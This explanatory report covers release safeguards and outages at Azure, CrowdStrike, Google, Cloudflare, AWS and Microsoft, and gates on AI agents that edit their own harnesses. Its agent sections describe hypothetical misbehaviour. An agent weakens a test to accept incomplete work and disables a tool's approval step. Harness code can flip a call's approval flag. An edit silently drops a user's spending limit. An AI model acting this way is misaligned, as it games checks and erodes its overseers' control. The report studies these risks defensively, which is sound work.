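A canary test starts with a known change. Microsoft's Azure cloud has more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45 per cent of its clusters receive several on the same day. When machines begin to fail, engineers first have to find out which update was responsible, if any. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the system that does this:

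1. Gandalf forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, based on the past 30 days, and flags counts more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
2. It treats each fault as evidence against updates that reached the machine beforehand, especially within the previous hour, and as evidence in favour of updates that arrived afterwards. It also checks whether the fault occurs mainly on machines that received the update.
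3. A classifier trained on past cases decides whether to stop the update, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects.

A fast analysis covers the first hour after an update, when most catastrophic problems appear. A slower one covers 30 days, whereas Azure validates a new index for at most 72 hours. In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after a network update because its installation script had missed one version of the hardware.

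Delays also make it harder to identify which update caused a failure. Another faulty update deleted a folder, but nothing failed until a customer's later update needed that folder, so Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update.

Li and colleagues report that, for updates to the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf had a precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) of 92.4 per cent and a recall (the share of real problems it caught) of 100 per cent. The recall figure means only that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller problems.

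For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf's reported precision is 94.9 per cent and its reported recall is 99.8 per cent. It raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 problems, which is a recall of about 95 per cent by the usual definition. The published 99.8 per cent appears to be the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing.

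Teams with few engineers prefer fewer false alarms, while those running critical services want to catch every fault. One team dismissed Gandalf's order to stop an update because the faults appeared in another component. After Gandalf stopped the update again at a later stage, the team investigated and found that its own change had caused the faults.

### An error budget for self-modification

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply an error budget to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. Such proofs are rarely practical for systems that learn, so the statistical version accepts a change if it passes a test within the budget. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement then stays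 below a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The system can't edit the evaluator, the budget records or the rules for access to test data.
- It fixes the candidate before drawing new test data.
- Every test uses up its share of the budget, even if the candidate fails or someone interrupts the test.
- The score and the mix of tasks stay the same.

In one experiment, a program adjusted how finely it divided a range when calculating integrals. It considered 40 proposed changes in each of 2,000 runs. When it accepted whatever looked better in eight quick comparisons, it accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the error budget, it accepted none, and the share of problems solved at the end rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent. This took 8.9 times as many evaluations. But an ordinary sequential test of each change, without a shared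 budget, also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit here came from confirming changes on new data.

In a second simulation, the budget did reduce errors. Without it, 3.4 to 4 per cent of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement, compared with at most 0.2 per cent with it. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect. It also blocked useful changes. When the available improvements were small, the system accepted an average of 0.3 useful changes per run with the budget and 1.3 without it.

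Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier, which changed the model's weights. The gate accepted the first candidate, which was 11.9 percentage points more accurate. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the gate rejected it because the gain disappeared on newly drawn test images. Selection bias would produce this pattern. Two decisions are too few to measure a long-term error rate. The revised paper no longer counts several earlier results as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds reported for them didn't support acceptance.

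*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits for tasks that an agent failed before it edited its own harness and tasks that it completed. Suppose an agent fails 30 per cent of its tasks, and after an edit, gains on those tasks add 5 points to its overall score. If its results on the other 70 per cent change by at most 4 points on average, they lower the overall score by at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points, so the edit gains at least 2.2 points overall. Results on some individual tasks may still get much worse.

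The gate in the experiment was very strict. It tested candidates on 48 data-science programming tasks and accepted only 2 of 288. On separate tasks, about a third of the candidates appeared to meet the target, though these estimates were rough. Further runs gave evidence that one of the rejected candidates was a real improvement. Its estimated gain on previously failed tasks had been 14.6 points, but so few tasks justified confidence in a gain of only 3.8, below the 5 the rule required.

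*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines the Statistical Gödel Machine's budget with sequential tests of harness edits. An edited agent changes the data used to judge it. The design tries to correct for this, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe. The live coding experiments omitted this check because it took too long to run.

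## What happened when automatic changes got past their checks?

Large operators usually release a change in stages, starting with a few machines or users. Several of the largest recent outages began with changes that skipped these stages or passed through them without causing visible harm.

### How operators stage a release

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centres into regions, and each region into several Availability Zones. AWS says one of its most important release rules is to avoid changing more than one zone in a region at the same time. If a change breaks a service in one zone, the service can still run in the others.

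A release at Amazon starts with a "one-box" stage, which covers a very small part of a service's capacity, and then moves through groups of regions called waves. In IPS News' *At Amazon, it’s a ‘hands-off’ approach to continuous integration*, Amazon's Clare Liguori explains that waves of increasing size balance risk against speed. Graphite, which makes code-review tools, says Amazon typically waits at least one hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first wave and two to four hours after each later wave. With those waits, a hypothetical release with six waves, each beginning with a one-box stage, would need at least 26 hours to reach every region.

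Waiting tests nothing if nobody uses the changed function, so Amazon's pipelines can also wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100. A hundred requests are enough to expose frequent errors, but in the service from the previous section they would reliably reveal only slowdowns of about 20 per cent or more.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, releases software in stages, by customer as well as by location. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes releases that go first to its employees, then to customers with free accounts, then to growing shares of everyone else. Each team decides in advance which measurements indicate failure, how fast the release may proceed and what happens if a stage fails. The release system rolls back failed changes automatically.

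Many releases also come with an off switch. A feature flag is a setting that turns a new function on or off without another release, so engineers can install the code everywhere and then enable it gradually. A kill switch turns off something already in use.

Most public evidence about how these protections fail comes from reports that operators write after large outages. AWS lists seven for events between August 2019 and October 2025, about one a year. Operators rarely write such reports about changes that worked or that the stages stopped early, so the reports can't show how often staged release fails. They also cover only some kinds of outage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes drone strikes on data centres, a power failure and a cooling failure.

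Few of the outages below involved self-tuning software. Two began when software updated itself from measurements of traffic or capacity, but the tuner had not chosen a poor setting in either case. The faults were in how changes reached the machines, a step that self-tuning systems also depend on.

### Data that spread faster than code

Running programs read data such as settings, policies and lists of known threats. Operators often release this data faster than code because it contains no new instructions. But new data can trigger a bug in the code that reads it, even if that code has run without trouble for years.

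CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers. The company released new versions of the program in stages, but it didn't do the same for new threat-detection content. In March 2024, it stress-tested a new type of content and released the first example, followed by three more in April. All four worked. On 19 July, it released two more. An automatic validator should have rejected one, but a bug in the validator let it pass. The faulty content made Falcon read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed Windows.

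CrowdStrike gives three reasons for its confidence in the July release: the tests in March, trust in the validator and the success of the earlier content. Only the validator had examined the new files. A staged release would have tested them on a small number of computers first, regardless of what the validator had missed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and planned to stagger future ones, according to Digital Watch's *CrowdStrike blames quality control bug for faulty update*. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes a check, added on 25 July, to stop the code from reading outside the permitted memory. The company also hired two outside security firms to review the code and the release process.

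Two weeks before the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, Google added new checks to Service Control, a program that enforces quotas and other policies for its cloud customers. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change happened during the release, so every region passed without running that part. This account is Google's, as reproduced by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, on its status page.

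On 12 June, Google added a policy with blank fields, which the new code couldn't handle. Google copies policy data to all regions within seconds because quotas apply worldwide, so Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region, according to Google's report as quoted in Willison (2025).

Google acknowledged that the new checks should have had a feature flag, which would have let it enable them one region at a time. But a flag would have helped only if the unusual policy had arrived while some regions still had the checks off. To test the new code properly, Google would have had to add such a policy to one region first and wait for Service Control to process it. Amazon's minimum number of requests serves a similar purpose if it counts requests that reach the new code.

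### A file that changed every five minutes

Of these incidents, the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 involved the system closest to self-tuning. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model, trained on traffic through its network, to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the model's "features", the traits it uses to make this estimate. Software regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

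That morning, Cloudflare changed who could see certain tables in the database that supplies the file. The query that builds the file didn't specify which copy of the tables to use, so it began to return duplicates. The program that handles web traffic had reserved memory for 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200.

The limit of 200 was a guardrail against using too much memory, but the program had no safe way to handle a file that exceeded it. The newer version of the program failed and returned errors to visitors. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set Cloudflare to block likely bots turned away real people (Cloudflare, 2025). A monitor that counted only errors would have missed the older version's failure, because it produced wrong decisions instead of errors.

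Cloudflare was releasing the database change gradually, but this didn't limit the harm, because any database machine with the new permissions could produce a bad file that went to the whole network. Every five minutes, the query ran on one part of the database and produced a new file, which was bad if Cloudflare had already changed that part and good otherwise. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

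Engineers stopped the new files almost three hours after the first errors, then put an earlier file in place by hand. In its report, Cloudflare promised to check its own generated files as strictly as it checks data from customers, and to add more global kill switches.

A kill switch triggered the next outage, on 5 December. Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. It was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, from 128 KB to 1 MB. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

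The engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of code tried to read the skipped rule's result, which did not exist, and failed. Cloudflare (2025) says this bug had gone unnoticed for many years. For about 25 minutes, the failure affected customers who accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare had decided after the November outage to release configuration in stages, but had not finished the work.

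Security companies have a reason to send out data quickly, because customers remain exposed to a new threat until the update arrives, but a staged release can still be fast. If Cloudflare had turned off the testing tool on 1 per cent of servers and waited five minutes, it would probably have seen the errors at once. The tool did not affect customers, so a short delay in turning it off everywhere would have done no harm. Cloudflare has since concluded that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

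### Automatic deletion

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. The set of machines changes often as Amazon adds capacity or replaces broken hardware.

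A program called the DNS Planner monitors the machines and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, one in each of three Availability Zones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them interfered with each other. In this version, the plan numbers are invented:

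1. Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and starts to apply it to a list of DynamoDB addresses. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner writes many more plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to the whole list.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. It doesn't repeat the check from step 1, which is now out of date.
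4. Enactor B finishes by deleting plans much older than its own. It deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and the main address no longer leads to any machine.

With the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply another one, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

The newest plan from the Planner, a self-tuning program, was sound. The fault was in how the Enactors applied and deleted plans. If Enactor A had checked its plan's age again just before writing, it would have stopped. A rule against deleting the plan in use would also have prevented the outage, even with the race between the Enactors. Amazon turned off both programs worldwide and promised to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

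On 20 February 2026, another automatic deletion removed routes to Cloudflare customers who bring their own internet addresses. Cloudflare used to remove blocks of addresses, called prefixes, by hand when customers asked, but had written a regular task to do it automatically. The task was supposed to filter for prefixes awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter's name without a value. The server ignored the filter and returned all the prefixes, and the task began to delete them.

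In 50 minutes, the task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 IP prefixes that customers had brought to Cloudflare, one after another, before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have removed all of them in a little over three hours. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that tests had covered a customer's own request to remove a prefix, but not a task that changed customers' data without a request. The test environment's artificial data also failed to reveal the problem.

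The new task was part of the repairs after the November and December outages, as the reliability blog Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) also notes. Automating the manual work removed a source of human error, but it also removed a person who might have noticed that the list was far too long. Cloudflare planned to replace that judgement with a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too many prefixes, regardless of why the list is wrong.

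Smaller faults of the same kind continued through the year. In January, an error in an automated routing policy made a Cloudflare router in Miami announce routes it shouldn't have, according to Cloudflare. In July, the accidental removal of network routes disrupted Microsoft's cloud services for five hours (Cooter, 2026, *Microsoft’s Californian outage*).

### A fault that waited three months

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 shows a limit of staged release that longer waits would not easily remove. Most users of Exchange Online, the company's e-mail service, couldn't open their mailboxes. A Windows defect affecting a configuration specific to Exchange Online made network gateway servers stop responding under increased load.

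*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Microsoft began releasing the defective change in July and that it ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Tests before release missed the defect because the labs used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's Gandalf system looks for faults for 30 days after an update, which would have been too short to catch this one.

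Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced the servers' capacity, Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the loss of capacity at 14 per cent. Microsoft considered this combination of conditions normal, and healthy servers would have handled it.

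Once some servers had failed, the service automatically sent their traffic to the others. This usually protects users, but here it spread the failure. In an invented example, ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 850 arrive every second, so each server gets 85. If one fails, the other nine get about 94 each, which is still within their limit. If a second fails, the remaining eight get about 106 each, more than they can handle, so they all fail in turn. In the real outage, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding at the worst point.

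To stop such a cascade, the service would have to refuse some requests. In the example, with eight servers left, it would have to refuse 50 of the 850. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists a failed containment system as one of the causes.

### Guardrails that share a fault with what they guard

Simplex, the control design described at the start, works only if faults in the complex controller can't affect the simple one. A similar condition failed in several of these outages, where one fault disabled both a service and its protection.

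The three DNS Enactors ran in separate zones so that the loss of one zone wouldn't stop updates. That protects against a power failure or a broken machine. But the Enactors ran the same program and worked on the same records, so none could continue after the deletion. Google's regions were also physically separate, but they all crashed because they ran the same code and received the same policy.

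Cloudflare uses its own products to control access to its internal tools. During the 2025 outages, its security systems kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed, and some internal systems had failed along with the network. In November, customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't change their settings to get around the outage. The login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's service for keeping out bots, and Turnstile was down.

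A fallback may also fail to start because the component it replaces returns bad data instead of not responding. When DynamoDB failed, Amazon's customer support site moved to another region, as designed. The site checks each visitor's account with another system and can skip the check if that system doesn't respond. During the outage, that system returned invalid information, so the site didn't skip the check and locked out legitimate customers.

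Health checks can be wrong in the same way. Later in the Amazon outage, new machines entered service before their network settings had arrived. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing, even where the machines were healthy. Automatic failover then removed whole zones from some load balancers, the systems that distribute requests among machines, which left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors.

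Failover is a guardrail that depends on most of the system being healthy and on its measurements being right. Otherwise, it can remove capacity just when users need it most. To prevent this, Amazon limited how much capacity one load balancer may remove when health checks fail. The limit may leave some broken machines in service for longer, but it keeps a faulty check from removing most of the healthy ones.

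### Why reversing the change often wasn't enough

In most of these cases, engineers stopped the harmful change long before service returned to normal.

| Outage | Time until engineers stopped or corrected the cause | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 1 hour | 10 days until about 99% of computers were back |
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14½ hours for most services, 28 hours for the last database clusters |
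| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 hours 56 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

The December outage ended quickly because the change caused no lasting damage. Once the old setting was back, each server could handle the next request normally.

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad content, which protected computers that came online afterwards but couldn't by itself repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) puts the number of connected computers at about 99 per cent of the number before the update. The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete when they were counted.

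In Cloudflare's February outage, stopping the task didn't restore what it had deleted. Some customers had lost only their routes and could restore them from the control panel. Others had also lost the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again. The same database held both what customers had asked for and what the network was doing, so engineers couldn't compare the two and correct the differences. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for regular snapshots of the network's state, which would allow almost immediate reversal, but the snapshot system wasn't yet in production. Their summary gives the outage's total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour longer than their timeline shows.

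A system that comes back after an outage may also have more work than it can handle. Each of Amazon's physical servers has a lease from a management system, which must use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Without a current lease, a server can't start new virtual machines. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew them all. This took so long that the attempts timed out.

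If such a system can process 1,000 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes, only the first 5,000 of 20,000 simultaneous attempts will succeed. The other 15,000 expire in the queue, and their retries go to the back. If the system still processes the expired attempts, that takes another 15 minutes, and by then the retries have expired too. Amazon, which calls this state "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for it. Engineers eventually limited new work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored about three hours after DynamoDB's addresses were, but a backlog of network updates then delayed recovery for another five hours.

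Google had a similar problem in its June outage. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, according to BTW Media, and had an off switch in place within 40, according to Cyber Security News. But copies of Service Control restarted at the same time and overloaded the database they read from. BestHub's summary of Google's report attributes this to the lack of randomized backoff, a method that makes each program wait a different, increasing time before it tries again. BTW Media describes the full recovery as long and uneven.

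Rollback also helps little when engineers don't know which change to reverse. By November 2026, Microsoft's defective change was months old, so undoing that day's changes would not have removed it. Engineers first had to identify the defect, then restart each affected server, install the correction and restart the server again. Microsoft's business partners told Haranas that the outage lasted more than 24 hours.

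### Cloudflare's completed repairs

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work it began after the 2025 outages. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. It can handle the kind of data file that caused the November outage and the kind of switch that caused the December one. Teams can add other risky settings to the system as they find them. Cloudflare says its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once "in most cases".

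Cloudflare also changed what its programs do with bad data. If a program can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. If there isn't one, engineers have decided in advance whether the program should let traffic through with reduced protection or block it. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through. A payment system or a login check might need to block traffic instead, because letting everyone in could do more harm than an outage.

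Cloudflare created backup access to 18 important internal services after its engineers were locked out, and more than 200 employees practised using it in a drill on 7 April. Amazon promised to regularly test its process for recovering server leases. Such tests matter because recovery tools may go unused for years, as Cloudflare's kill switch had for the type of rule involved in December.

Cloudflare claims that the new measures would have prevented both 2025 outages, which is plausible because the change behind each one caused errors almost immediately. The measures offer less protection against faults like Microsoft's, which appear months after a change has passed every stage. Keeping the last working configuration helps only when a program can detect that the new one is bad. If the November file had contained 60 plausible but wrong features, the program would have loaded it without an error,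 and Cloudflare would have had to notice the harm from a change in the bot scores.

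## How do AI agents change their own tools, and what checks surround them?

The file that brought down Cloudflare's network in November 2025 came from a program that rewrote it every five minutes. AI agents also change running software, in their case their own, without a person writing the change. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), leading coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code and configuration.

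### What agents edit

Wei and colleagues distinguish edits to material that existing code reads, such as instructions and memories, from edits to the code itself. Most of these edits resemble changes that self-tuning software already makes.

| Part of the harness | Example of an edit | Similar change in self-tuning software |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A rule to check a file's path before deleting it | A hint to a database's optimizer |
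| Memory | A note that a service has renamed a field in its logs | Statistics about the data in a table |
| Skills | A saved procedure for diagnosing a crashed service | A stored query plan |
| Tool code | A function that looks up many spreadsheet cells at once | An ECO edit to C++ source code |
| Control logic | New code that decides which past messages the model sees | AlphaEvolve's inlining rule for LLVM |

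Agents least resemble self-tuning databases when they change their own instructions. An optimizer hint can slow a database but can't change a query's answer, whereas one new sentence in an agent's instructions can change which files it deletes. Plain-text instructions therefore need checking as much as code does.

Agents make these edits because reuse saves work. In a simulated office job that Wei and colleagues describe, a coding agent wrote its own tools for looking up and summarizing spreadsheet data. On the first spreadsheet, it made 3 tool calls instead of 13, but took 55 per cent longer because it had to write the tools. It began saving time and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on the second spreadsheet.

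Some designs limit what an edit can change. In *HarnessX* (2026), new code can attach to the agent's main loop at eight points, and each point allows only certain changes. Code that runs at the end of a step may read data but not alter it, and any attempt to alter it stops the system with an error. This resembles the interface in Sha's sorting example, which let the fast program rearrange items but not add or delete any. The limits in *HarnessX* are looser, though, because code attached just before a tool runs may change both the tool's input and the flag that marks the call as approved.

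Separate edits can also combine. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* gives the example of an agent that changes a test to accept incomplete work, then lets a new tool write data, then turns off that tool's approval step. A log that recorded all three as "self-improvement" would hide the difference between them.

### Between tasks or during one

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for keeping work and self-modification apart. While the agent works on a task, it can read its saved tools and knowledge but not change them. Later, a separate phase examines what went wrong and proposes edits. In their example, an agent calculates response times from a cloud service's logs until an update renames a field and the calculation fails. The second phase writes a new log reader with tests and saves it only if they pass.

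Other agents edit themselves in the middle of a task, much as V8 recompiles a program while it runs. Such an edit can help immediately, but its first test is the user's own task, as happens when Oracle runs a new query plan for the first time. An edit made between tasks can be tested before any work depends on it, much as engineers freeze and test MLGO's models before release.

### Rewriting tested on benchmarks

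*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early agent that rewrote its own code and measured the result. It began as a simple coding agent with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code.

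Every new agent first attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the strongest agents went on to a total of 200. These stages end most failures early to save computing time, as a canary release does to protect users.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The gains held when the researchers put a newer model into both the original agent and the rewritten one. The original then solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten one 59.5 per cent.

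Zhang and colleagues archived every agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. An index gate that worked this way would fill a database with harmful indexes, but Zhang and colleagues were searching for a good design and did not use any of the agents for real work. They ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated environments) with time limits. The agents could not edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive.

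### Exo's guardian

Krentsel and colleagues designed Exo to let an agent edit itself while doing real work. The agent can change its tools, prompts, memory procedures and even its method for deciding when to change itself. This editable part starts at about 1,000 lines of code. A protected part of about 20,000 lines holds passwords and keys, the controls for the agent's sandbox, and a history of every message and tool call, which the system can add to but never erase.

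The protected part also contains the guardian, which decides whether a new version of the editable code takes over:

next version = π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, otherwise π

Here π is the running version, π′ is the proposed version, s is the current state, including the history, and G is the guardian's test, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The agent can write any code but can't activate it itself.

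The rule is only as strong as G. By default, the guardian checks whether the new version builds, meaning that the system can assemble it into a program. Suppose an agent rewrites the code that shortens long conversations, and the new code drops the user's instruction to spend no more than $100. The new version still builds, so the guardian activates it. Databases test new indexes much more thoroughly, although a bad index usually only slows things down. Oracle reruns past queries with the index before making it available to users, and Azure measures the index's effect for at least 30 minutes.

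Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest stronger guardians, which could run a trial in a copy of the environment or ask a person. They also note that the protection fails if the agent can write to the protected part, as it can in Exo's more permissive development setup. If a new version builds but then hangs, something outside it must have the authority to stop it and start another.

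Their experiments measure savings, not the guardian's effect on safety. They compared Exo with two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi, in an online role-playing game, with all three using the same model.

| Goal in the game | Exo | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum combat skills | $3.71 | $7.26 | $7.95 |
| The same goal again, with a new account | $1.92 | $6.87 | $10.89 |
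| Crafting a piece of armour | $2.99 | $3.90 | $3.41 |
| Quests, per point earned | $0.28 | $0.24 | $0.21 |

Ten minutes into the combat task, Exo had spent about $0.31, roughly twice as much as the others, because it was writing a tool that carried out many attacks in one step. It became cheaper than Pi after 25 minutes and cheaper than Codex after 86. On quests, Exo never recovered the cost of writing tools, because quests differ and a tool written for one was of little use in the next. Oracle's indexing task avoids the equivalent mistake by comparing an index's estimated upkeep with its savings. Exo has no such rule and leaves the judgement to the model. The combat and crafting figures each come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about the size of the saving.

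A better-controlled test used AppWorld, a benchmark of requests involving everyday apps. Exo learned on 50 tasks and then worked on 100 variants from the same scenarios, so the test favoured reuse. It passed 96.9 per cent, the same share as an identical agent that couldn't edit its harness, and spent $0.14 per task instead of $0.36. Including the learning period, it saved 43 per cent. With a much weaker model, GPT-5-mini, Exo made few edits, did not reuse the tools it wrote, and saved almost nothing.

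### Replaying old work before keeping a rule

A stricter check tests a proposed edit on saved tasks, and the simplest version compares average scores. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes SkillOpt, which edits written instructions and keeps an edit only if the average score on its validation cases rises. A higher average can hide tasks that got worse, just as a database's shorter total running time can hide queries that slowed down.

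*Self-Harness* (2026) adds a second set of tasks, hidden from the part of the system that proposes edits, to check for regressions. Wei and colleagues object that it reuses the same set in every round. Each decision then depends partly on chance features of those tasks, so a run of successes becomes less convincing over time.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, examine individual cases instead of an average, as Oracle's indexing does with statements. Their agent may write only rules for its own behaviour, which a separate program accepts or rejects:

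1. An evaluator scores each turn of the agent's work from 0 to 1. It raises an alert if progress stalls for ten turns at a low score, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below its earlier peak.
2. A second set of scores checks whether a particular step went wrong, for example a tool call. If so, the system saves the session as a case.
3. The agent reads the alert and writes a rule to prevent the failure.
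4. The system replays up to three saved failures of that kind with the new rule in force. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are sessions where some of the scores were good.

The system keeps the rule if the score it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failure and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. In the paper's example, an agent keeps applying a destructive action to the wrong file and writes a rule to verify the path first. The system keeps this rule if the relevant score rises by 0.30 and nothing else gets worse, but removes it if the agent also does worse on a protected case.

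Replay reached a verdict on 803 rules:

| Verdict | Rules |
|---|---|
| Kept | 420 |
| Rejected because a protected case got worse, although the target improved | 211 |
| Rejected because the target did not improve | 172 |

Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 had fixed the problem they were written for but damaged something else. A gate that tested only the original failure would have kept all of them. For the same reason, Azure evaluates an index by its effect on the whole workload.

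The count of 211 could be too high or too low. Each replayed session has four main scores, so five sessions give 20 chances for a random dip to cause the rejection of a harmless rule. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat any replays to measure how often this happens. But two protected cases are very few, and the system doesn't select them for relevance to the new rule. They also come only from sessions in which something went wrong, so the gate can't detect when a rule ruins a task that the agent has always done perfectly.

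About two-thirds of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed skipped this gate and went to a weaker "forward trial", which counts how often the failure recurs in the next three sessions. When there is no earlier record, the system assumes the failure used to happen every time, so a rule passes unless the failure occurs in all three sessions. The forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a replay would have meant rebuilding the whole test environment, so every rule went to the forward trial, and none was rejected. Oracle faces a similar obstacle with inserts and updates.

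### Whether the rules helped

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the self-healing system in 16 pairings of four models with four sets of tasks. The task-completion score was higher with the system in every pairing, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.03. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two pairings. In the larger of these, which used 166 AppWorld tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723.

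Sixteen results in the same direction are some evidence that the system had an effect. If it had none and the pairings were independent, such a result would occur by chance about once in 65,000 experiments. But the pairings were not independent, because all four models worked on the same tasks and each pairing ran with the same random seed. The comparison also can't show that the gate was responsible. That would have required a third group of agents that kept every rule they wrote, which the researchers describe but did not run.

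Rules that pass separately can do harm together. In one pairing, the number of active rules grew from an average of 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last, while the agent went from an advantage of 0.017 to a deficit of 0.016. A second check replays all the saved cases with all the current rules, but it reacts only if a case loses at least 0.05. This loss was small and spread over many tasks. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the model may have had too much to read.

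Indexes accumulate in databases in a similar way, and Oracle drops those that no query uses. An unhelpful rule is harder to identify than an unused index, because the agent may still read it often. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a production system that answers questions about sports data, recommends reviewing old rules as the agent improves, removing those it no longer needs, and running regression tests after each removal.

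The checking also raised spending on models to 1.72 times the original amount and made tasks take between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waits for its scores after every turn. Oracle's live plan checks, by comparison, added about 1 per cent to compilation time. A database can count processor time and blocks read with almost no overhead, whereas another model has to judge much of an agent's work.

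### Limits on cost and on suspicious gains

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that searches for solutions to problems a program can check. The agent's prompts, tools, skills and memory are editable. The scoring programs, hidden test data, budgets and version history are in a kernel that the agent can't write to. The kernel also applies several limits, most of which have close counterparts in self-tuning software.

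| Limit in the Infinity Machine | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| An edit may change at most 12 files, all in the editable part | QO-Advisor changes one optimizer rule per job |
| The score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks | Oracle's threshold for a slower statement |
| The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run | Oracle's estimate of an index's upkeep |
| A gain above 0.3 waits for a person to review it | ECO's human review, which covers every edit |
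| A single run stops at a spending cap, normally $4 | Oracle's time limit on each test run |

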